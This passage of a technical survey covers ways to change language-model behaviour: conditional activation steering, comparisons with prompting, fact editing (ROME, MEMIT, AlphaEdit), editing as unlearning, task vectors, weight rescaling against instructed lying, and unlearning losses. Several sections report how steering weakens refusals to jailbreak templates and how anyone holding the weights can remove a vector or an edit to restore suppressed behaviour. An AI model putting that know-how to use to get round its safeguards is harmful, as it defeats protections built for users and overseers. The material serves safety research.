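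Steering still has all its drawbacks on prompts that meet the condition. The check can also miss cases, such as a user who hints at an opinion without stating it, and the model remains sycophantic in those cases. The provider also can't build this condition into the weights.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, replace the on-off switch with a strength that varies from token to token. They looked at how a prompt makes a model sycophantic, by taking replies that Llama-3.2-3B had written under such a prompt and computing the activations on those replies with and without it. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering pushes them all equally. Their method learns where to push:

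$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w^\top h + b)\,z$$

Training adjusts the direction $z$, as well as $w$ and $b$, which set the strength for each token. When $w^\top h + b$ is negative, the activation does not change.

This kind of gate doesn't necessarily reduce the damage. Yang and colleagues compared a single-layer version on Gemma-2-2B with ReFT-r1, which trains a constant vector. Responses expressed the target concept somewhat more with the gated method (0.78 points on a two-point scale, against 0.68 with ReFT-r1), but relevance to the question fell by 0.59 points, against 0.32, and fluency by 0.38, against 0.21. However, the concept was supposed to appear in every response, so the test included no prompts on which the gate should have stayed shut. A trait that matters only in some conversations, such as sycophancy, would be a fairer test of whether conditional steering avoids damaging responses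 in the rest.

### What steering costs compared with a prompt

The obvious alternative to a vector is an instruction in the prompt. To compare the two, Yang and colleagues used 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, to make two Gemma 2 models express concepts from a list of 500. A language model graded how clearly each response expressed the concept. The researchers also measured eleven possible side effects, including losses of fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability, and changes in social bias, jailbreak success and false refusals. They scaled each loss to the range of its measure and averaged the results.

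No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects. The strongest was the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts at every layer. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 and worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their ranges. This ranking weights all the measures equally, so a provider that cares mainly about one could rank the methods differently.

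The plain difference of means did much worse than prompting. On the smaller model, it raised concept expression by 0.31 points, compared with 0.96 for a prompt, and lowered fluency by 0.26 points, compared with 0.01. When the difference of means was used with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept came through about as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much.

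*Mind the Performance Gap* by Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) reported larger side effects from steering with sparse-autoencoder features. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a description of a behavior, finds features that distinguish examples of it and chooses a value for each feature. They used it to steer two Llama models toward 14 styles, such as humorous, concise and misleading, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions.

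| | Llama 8B: style (0–5) | Llama 8B: accuracy | Llama 70B: style (0–5) | Llama 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested style than a prompt did, but it made answers much less accurate. The coherence of the 8B model's responses also fell, from 4.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale. Accuracy varied a lot with the style. The 8B model still answered 61% of the questions correctly with a concise style, but only 25% with an educational style, which is no better than guessing.

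Some of these errors may be formatting errors, because a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues also used the tool's default strengths. Weaker settings might have preserved more accuracy, so the results are better evidence about this tool's defaults than about clamping in general.

Both studies asked models to add something, which prompts are well suited to, so they are weaker evidence about removing a habit. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved scores unrelated to their target, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. A provider therefore can't use the side effects of adding a trait to predict the side effects of removing it.

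In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to those a provider might want to change, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. They fixed one strength for each method in advance, as a provider would probably have to. To pass, a method had to control the behavior reliably, preserve general ability and keep working when the prompt changed.

Ding and colleagues published combined verdicts on the refusal task for contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention, each applied to four models. All eight combinations failed the test of control. The test was strict, since inference-time intervention on Gemma-7B failed even though it raised the rate of target answers from 32% to 74%. Contrastive activation addition preserved general ability on all four models, while inference-time intervention preserved it on none. But they had chosen the steering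 strengths that gave the most control without considering lost ability, so weaker steering might have done better.

Adding a role to the prompt or rewording its template changed the average probability of the target answer by between −0.15 and +0.13 on the hallucination and refusal tasks. Encoding the prompt in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits, brought that probability to between 0.46 and 0.51 for both methods on every model. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that steering is brittle. But the models may have been unable to read the encoded questions and guessed between two answers, in which case the result isn't evidence against steering.

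### Steering one trait can weaken refusals

A vector can also affect behavior that seems unrelated to its trait. Li and colleagues steered six models along nine traits and measured how often each complied with harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test. They sent the requests unchanged and inside two simple templates meant to get around refusals. Depending on the trait, the model and the template, steering raised the compliance rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without a template, the change was usually below 15 points.

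Steering toward sycophancy generally made the models easier to misuse, and subtracting the same vector made them harder to misuse. A provider might also want to remove hostility to LGBTQ rights, but subtracting the vector for that trait weakened the models' refusals, because adding it made them refuse more, including when they should have helped.

Li and colleagues trace this to how each trait vector lines up with a direction associated with refusing. Some vectors point partly along that direction, and others point partly against it. With one of the two templates, the degree of overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in a trait's effect on compliance in five of the six models. But removing the overlapping part from each vector before using it reduced the average change in compliance by only 11 to 25%, so overlap with this one direction predicts the change well but explains only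 a small part of it. Refusal may involve several directions, and later layers may also rebuild the removed part.

A provider that only checks MMLU could miss all of this. Li and colleagues report that general ability was nearly unchanged, but their evidence is weak. They tested three traits, not including sycophancy, and scores moved by up to 8.5 points on Llama-2-7B and 12.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-7B scored 22% throughout, which is worse than guessing. On a second, trivia test, all four Qwen models got exactly the same score under every steering condition. That would be strange for a real intervention, so the test may not have picked up the steering at all.

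A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* by Li and Kasneci (2026), provides better evidence. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering toward three traits raised the average attack success rate from 9.0% to 26.8%, while the MMLU score fell by less than one point for each trait.

Li and Kasneci also propose a remedy, which they call CAST, for "constrained ablation for safe steering". Other researchers use the same abbreviation for conditional activation steering, the kind that switches on only when a condition holds. Li and Kasneci's method has no switch. It corrects the vector once, before anyone uses it, by removing a learned direction $r$ of length 1:

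$$v^* = v - r(r^\top v)$$

It then stretches $v^*$ back to the length of the original vector. To find $r$, the method minimizes a loss $L_{\text{safety}}$, which is high when the steered model is less likely than the unsteered one to begin a refusal to a harmful request. The search has two constraints:

$$\min_r\, L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le \varepsilon_f$$

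The first constraint keeps the steered behavior close to what the original vector produced, and the second prevents new refusals of harmless requests. During training, each constraint has a weight that rises while the constraint is violated and falls otherwise. For a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, the search takes about 90 minutes on one processor.

The next table gives average attack success over three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven conditions. The conditions were unmodified requests, three fixed templates and three automated attacks not included in training.

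| Average attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| CAST | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

On average, the corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original effect on behavior, depending on the model. Some effects may have grown because rescaling the vector to its original length amplifies whatever remains in it. False refusals barely changed on ordinary instructions and rose by up to about four points on borderline ones.

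Li and Kasneci's results partly support their conclusion that steering's harm to safety can be separated from its intended effect. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-14B, a strict limit $\varepsilon_e$ preserved most of the effect (1.52 points of the original 1.64) and brought attack success 2.7 points below that of the unsteered model. Loosening the limit lowered attack success by another 1.3 points but left only 0.65 points of the effect.

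Adding a sycophancy vector to Qwen2.5-7B's activations raised average attack success by 10.6 points but raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have concluded that the vector did almost nothing. With CAST, attack success was 5.5 points lower than for the unsteered model.

Subtracting a trait vector can also make a model less safe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original vectors for the three main traits weakened refusals whether Li and Kasneci added or subtracted them. At the strongest subtraction, the success rate of one automated attack rose by an average of 23.6 points. A provider that steers against a trait therefore needs to test refusals in the direction and at the strength it uses.

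### Who can switch the steering off

Steering suppresses a behavior without removing anything from the model. The layers before the intervention still produce the activations that lead to flattery, and the layers after it would still turn those activations into flattering text if they received them. Publishing a steering vector with a model therefore helps users who want the behavior gone, but anyone can still get the behavior by running the weights without the vector.

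If the provider keeps the weights private, users can't remove the vector. They can still try to bring the behavior back through the prompt, but a vector may resist this better than an instruction does. Bao and colleagues wrote user requests that told the model to leave out the concept it was supposed to express. Prompting alone was the easiest method to override, and vectors acting on every token were the hardest. However, the same vectors had nearly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, so a provider that used them for their resistance would also make its model less capable.

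A private provider can also correct mistakes quickly. If steering against sycophancy makes the model rude, the provider can lower the strength the same day. But it has to apply the vector in every product that runs the model and recheck it whenever the weights change. If a customer fine-tunes the model, the provider can compute a new vector afterwards or use preventative steering during fine-tuning.

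All of this protection disappears if someone steals the weights. That hardly matters for sycophancy, because a thief would gain little from a model that flatters people, but it matters a great deal for knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible.

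## Editing the stored weights directly

Embedded steering is a weight edit that acts along a whole direction in activation space, whatever the topic. Other weight edits target a single fact, or weaken a behavior by shifting or rescaling many weights at once.

### Changing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), the best-known method for editing facts. ROME edits the second matrix of one MLP, $W$, and treats it as a store of keys and values. A key $k$ is the matrix's input vector, and the value $v = Wk$ is its output. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" represents the subject, and the value carries information about the Space Needle that later layers can use to predict "Seattle".

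To change the fact, the developer needs a new matrix $W'$ that turns the subject's key $k_*$ into a new value $v_*$. Many matrices do that. ROME chooses the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least. If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, it solves

$$\min_{W'} \lVert W'K - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*,$$

and the answer is

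$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Here $Wk_*$ is the old value, and $C = KK^\top$ measures how much the existing keys lie along each direction. Nobody has a list of the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the keys the model computes on Wikipedia text.

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_*$, as required. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

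$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Like a gradient step on one token, ROME's edit pushes the layer's output in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on how closely the new input resembles the edited one. The matrix $C$ changes how that resemblance is measured. Suppose $k_* = (1,1)$ and ordinary keys lie mostly along the first coordinate, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key $(1,0)$ then receives 10% of the change made at $k_*$, compared with 50% if $C$ were the identity matrix, and the key $(0,1)$ receives 90%. ROME therefore has less effect on keys along directions that are common in ordinary text, and more on keys along rare ones.

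The developer finds $k_*$ by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random prefixes and averaging the keys. The developer then uses gradient descent, with the weights fixed, to find the vector $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty limits changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. In GPT-2 XL, edits made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% with reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. In one example, they edited the model to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. The edited model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described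 another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer.

### Thousands of facts

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeating it doesn't scale. After 10,000 ROME edits on ordinary factual questions, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gave the new answer only 21% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts had dropped from 27.0% to 0.9%. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, reported that failure along with their alternative, MEMIT, which computes one change for all the facts together:

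$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to change, the columns of $V_1$ are their new values, and $R$ is the difference between those values and what the current matrix produces. $C_0$ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant. A larger constant preserves old knowledge better but fits the new facts less closely. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). After MEMIT edited the same 10,000 facts, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%.

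That was a single batch, but requests to correct or delete something arrive over months, and each new batch changes a matrix that earlier batches have already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked sequential edits to GPT-J and found that MEMIT lasted through more edits than ROME. With both methods, the model's accuracy on facts about similar subjects fell steadily.

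Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, deal with this by restricting the directions an edit may use. Let $K_0$ hold the keys of knowledge to preserve, and let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the directions those keys don't use at all, so that $PK_0 = 0$. For any change $\Delta$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The preserved keys therefore still produce their old values, however large $\Delta$ is. The full update is

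$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1},$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that later edits don't overwrite them.

In practice the guarantee is approximate. Fang and colleagues build $K_0$ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, and with that many keys, normally no direction is completely unused. They therefore count a direction as free if the corresponding eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$ is below 0.01. The guarantee also doesn't cover knowledge that the sample represents poorly. The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 sequential edits from CounterFact, made in batches of 100.

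| | New answer preferred (%) | Same, reworded prompt (%) | Similar subjects keep the true answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT score close to that. AlphaEdit does far better, but its score in the last column still fell by more than 20 points.

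### What many edits do to the rest of the model

With the older methods, Llama 3's scores on six general language tests were approaching zero after 2,000 edits. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that even with a repaired version of ROME that avoids sudden collapse, the model slowly loses ability as edits accumulate. With AlphaEdit, the scores stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues tested.

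Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed those results and continued to 10,000 edits. Several of Llama 3 8B's abilities declined steadily after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The older GPT-J declined much less, though its scores were lower to begin with.

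XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. Llama 3 8B's score on it was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. None of the edits concerned refusals, so a developer who corrects facts in bulk needs to retest safety behavior as well as knowledge.

Their results on the edited facts are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer only 48 or 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000. It would be strange for 5,000 more edits to repair a model that the first 5,000 had broken, and Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that the recovery may be an artifact of the evaluation. The fall at 5,000 could also be an artifact. The decline in general ability on Llama 3 8B is better evidence of a limit, because they tested the model every 1,000 edits and saw the decline on several tests.

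A more basic problem appeared at 2,000 edits, well within the range AlphaEdit is supposed to handle. The probability scores matched those in the original paper almost exactly, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely bug in the released code for generating text, but avoiding it helped only the unedited models. They couldn't determine whether the editing caused the incoherence. A score of 99% on CounterFact shows only that a model gives one answer a higher probability than another, which is possible even when the text it writes is incoherent.

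AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. On Gemma 2 2B, the new answer beat the true one only 45% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is the normalization after Gemma's MLPs, which can also break embedded steering. On Phi-3, editing changed almost nothing. But the unedited Phi-3 was already close to chance on this test, while other models strongly favored the true answers. The Phi-3 result may therefore reflect a problem with the test setup. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B.

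### Deleting a fact by editing in a refusal

Any of these editors can be used to delete a fact by making the new answer "I don't know". The developer computes a $v_*$ that leads to a refusal and writes it into the matrix in the usual way. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five editors used this way with four methods that train the model to forget. They tried to make Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B forget the answers to 40 questions about real facts learned in pretraining, such as who wrote a famous novel. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the models on invented business contracts, then tried to delete the answers to 20 questions about those contracts.

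The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many of the words in the correct answer appear in the model's response. Each cell shows the score on the forget set, where lower is better, followed by the score on the retain set, where higher is better. Gradient difference is a training method that raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the real answer.

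| Forget / retain | Llama 2, real facts | Mistral, real facts | Llama 2, contracts | Mistral, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
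| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |

Li and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit and WISE are strong competitors to unlearning, especially for knowledge from pretraining. This holds on Llama 2, where both editors produced more forgetting and more retention than gradient difference. On Mistral, gradient difference made the model forget the real facts completely while keeping retention at 0.52, which is arguably better than AlphaEdit's result and clearly better than WISE's. On the contracts, no editor combined forgetting and retention as well as gradient difference did. The editors were at a disadvantage, though, because gradient difference trains on retain data and they don't.

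ROME removed the answers by breaking the model, and so did MEMIT on Llama 2. Every deleted question can have the same answer, so Li and colleagues joined five questions into one long prompt with a single refusal. This reduced 80 edits to 16, and both editors did much better. On Llama 2's real facts, both then matched AlphaEdit and did slightly better than gradient difference.

WISE stores new answers in an added side memory, and GRACE, the fifth editor, stores them in a separate codebook. Fang and colleagues class both as methods that leave the original parameters unaltered, so neither is strictly a weight edit. Anyone with the files could run the model without the addition, as with a detachable LoRA adapter. GRACE also showed almost no forgetting in these tests.

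Rewording the questions brought some answers back. On Llama 2's real facts, the forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit, from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE and from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference. AlphaEdit was the most robust of the methods that left the model usable, but the edited model's answers could be bizarre. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, it replied "204 years ago". The problem went away in this example when the model first wrote a suitable refusal for each question and that refusal was used as the new answer. Even then, 20 human raters gave AlphaEdit's answers an average of about 2 out of 5 for trustworthiness.

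Questions that ask for the same fact through a different subject are a harder problem. Suppose a developer has edited a model to refuse when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The edit acts on the key for the book's title. A user who asks what Jane Austen wrote produces a key for "Jane Austen" instead, and the edit does almost nothing unless the two keys happen to be similar. The ROME paper acknowledges that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reversed sentence takes two edits. To delete a fact thoroughly, the developer has to think of every subject through which someone could ask for it. That may be possible for one novel, but for a field such as virology it would mean listing thousands of facts and their variants, and there would soon be enough edits that Llama 3 would start to lose other abilities.

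### Where a fact is and where editing works

Meng, Bau and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. Then they added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and copied the saved activations back a few at a time. If restoring an activation restores the answer, that activation carries information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP activations in the middle layers had a large effect at the subject's last token. ROME also worked best, on average, when it edited those layers at that token.

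In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether individual facts should be edited where tracing locates them, as those averages suggest. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried to edit each one at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing them within that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

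ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. They also repeated the analysis with other measures of success, with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with different goals. When the goal was erasure, meaning that the edit only had to make the true answer less probable, the layer explained much less of the variation on average (58.5%), which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing still never explained more than another 3.2%.

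Their suggested explanation, which they didn't test, is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If this is right, it matters more for removal than for correction. A developer who only wants a model to give an updated answer may not care whether the old one remains in the weights. But an edit that produces "I don't know" from one layer may leave the fact intact in the others, which would suppress it without removing it.

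Interpretability can still help a developer choose which weights to edit, but the developer should test edits at several places in the model before trusting a map of where it stores information. The same applies to localized unlearning, which limits further training to selected parts of a model. A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues studied short English statements in models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the results may differ for broader skills or larger models.

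### Subtracting what fine-tuning would add

A tendency such as toxicity has no single subject whose key a developer could edit. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed fine-tuning a copy of the model to have *more* of the unwanted behavior and then moving the original weights the opposite way. With original weights $\theta_0$ and the copy's weights $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$, the task vector is $\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0$, and the edited model is

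$$\theta = \theta_0 - \lambda(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0).$$

The developer chooses the strength $\lambda$ using held-out data. The method resembles subtracting a steering vector, except that $\tau$ has one entry for each of the model's weights.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* tested this method on GPT-2 Large, an early model with no safety training. The original model wrote toxic text in 4.8% of samples, and a copy fine-tuned on toxic internet comments did so in 57%. Subtracting the task vector, the difference between the two models' weights, from the original reduced its rate to 0.8%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original on non-toxic comments reduced the rate less, to 1.8%, and raised perplexity more, to 17.2. Training it to increase its loss on toxic comments left it unable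 to predict ordinary text.

The method is still in use, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists toxic language, demographic bias and restricted knowledge among its targets. But fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model other things, such as informal grammar and how people write online, and subtraction removes some of those too. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that in Llama-2-7B the plain method couldn't reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. It instead compares the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated models, including ones fine-tuned on physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part the others don't share. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

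To remove dangerous knowledge this way, the developer would first have to create a model that is better at the dangerous subject, and then keep it secure. Anyone who obtains $\tau$ and $\lambda$ can also easily restore the exact original weights by adding $\lambda\tau$ to the edited ones.

### Rescaling selected weights

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to stop a model from obeying a particular kind of bad instruction, such as an order to lie. Their method needs no fine-tuned copy of the model and no gradients. They write each of 25 general-knowledge questions in two versions, one asking for a false answer and one for a true answer. Then they run the model on both versions and record how active each input of each weight matrix is.

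Let $n_j^F$ be the average activity of input $j$ on prompts that ask for falsehood, and $n_j^T$ its average on prompts that ask for the truth. Leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the score of weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\left(n_j^F - \frac{n_j^T}{r}\right).$$

For falsehood, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues set $r = 0.37$, so a score is positive only if the input is more than about 2.7 times as active when the model is told to lie. The method multiplies the top 4% of weights in each matrix by $1 + \alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to −0.5 halves these weights, −1 sets them to zero, and −1.25 reverses their sign and shrinks them to a quarter of their size. They picked $\alpha$ for each model on validation data, excluding settings that raised perplexity by 15% or more.

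The tests covered instructions to lie on two benchmarks and, with a separate edit, instructions to give sexist answers. The table averages results over five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt was an instruction to be honest or fair. The steering method was contrastive activation addition at one layer.

| | Honest answers, LIARS' BENCH (%) | Honest answers, AI Liar (%) | Sexist answers (%) |
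|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.0 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| Prompt | 77.4 | 53.8 | 30.2 |
| Steering | 78.7 | 74.8 | 50.9 |
| Rescaled weights | 84.9 | 79.4 | 24.3 |

Combining the edit with the fairness prompt reduced sexist answers to 11.9%. On honesty, the edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant for three of the five models. Part of the lead came from choosing among several sets of example prompts for each model, and the methods weren't all tuned equally, so the comparison with steering somewhat favors the edit.

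The edit also worked on single-message prompts in formats it wasn't built from, keeping 95.8% of answers honest, compared with 83.4% for steering. In conversations with several turns, the edit helped two models a great deal but made Phi-4-mini and Falcon3-3B less honest.

The edits for sexism lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points and raised perplexity by 4 to 14%. After editing, four models were 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as in fiction, usually because they corrected the facts instead. The edit against sexism also made Llama more honest when told to lie, although none of the prompts used to build the edit mentioned lying. The method seems to partly weaken obedience to instructions in general. It had no effect on lies that a model tells because of an incentive rather than an order.

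The choice of weights mattered, since changing only the low-scoring weights among the top 4% had almost no effect. But an earlier selection rule, which picks weights that rank highly on the lying prompts and not on the truthful ones, chose almost entirely different weights and also raised honesty on LIARS' BENCH, to 76.6%. As with facts, it seems the behavior can be changed from more than one place.

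Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues assume that an adversary can write prompts but can't change the weights. Under that assumption, the edit has an advantage over a system prompt, because a customer who controls the whole prompt can delete an instruction to be honest but can't undo the edit. Someone who has the weights can recover the original model by dividing the rescaled weights by $1 + \alpha$, unless $\alpha$ is exactly −1.

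## Unlearning by further training of a finished model

A developer can collect papers about a field such as virology, even though nobody can list every fact in it. Unlearning methods train the finished model on such a collection, called the forget set, and use gradient descent to find the weight changes. Nearly all of them minimize $\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r$, the forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, but some methods instead measure how far the new model's token probabilities or activations on that set have moved from the original model's. The methods differ more in the forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$.

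### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the forget set, $y$ is the answer to forget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. Minimizing this loss makes the answer less probable, roughly as if the original training ran backward.

The loss for gradient ascent has no minimum, since $\log p$ falls without limit as the unwanted answer's probability $p$ approaches zero. The gradient doesn't fade either. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple linear classifier, the update to the weights for the unwanted answer is proportional to $1 - p$. That factor is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore makes its largest changes for answers that are already unlikely,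 and it keeps making them for as long as training continues.

One test of unlearning used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can easily train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones. When the task was to forget two authors, gradient ascent came closest to the comparison model at the sixth training step and then quickly got worse, even with a retain loss. The best step to stop at varies unpredictably from case to case, and finding it this way requires a comparison model, which developers normally don't have.

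### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. NPO drops the preferred answer and keeps only the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

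Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

The weight is 1 when training starts ($r = 1$). Once training has cut an answer's probability to 1% of its original value, the weight is about 0.02 if $\beta = 1$, so that answer has almost no further influence. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

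The TOFU experiments used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with the comparison model on the forgotten questions. When the task was to forget 10% of the dataset's authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while preserving most of the model's other abilities. With a heavier retain loss, it also passed at 50% and 90%. Passing means that the test found no significant difference, which doesn't establish that the two models are alike. The model had also learned about these authors in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning, and facts from pretraining may be harder to separate from the rest of what a model knows.

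Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as retention. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model gives a wrong name in a well-formed sentence, much as the comparison model does.

### Losses defined on activations

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probabilities of answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations at one layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

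$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\ell(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_\ell(x) - h^0_\ell(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ is a fixed length, $\alpha$ is the weight of the retain term and $h^0_\ell$ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The first term pulls the activations for all forget data toward the same point, $cu$. The second keeps activations on retain data where they were.

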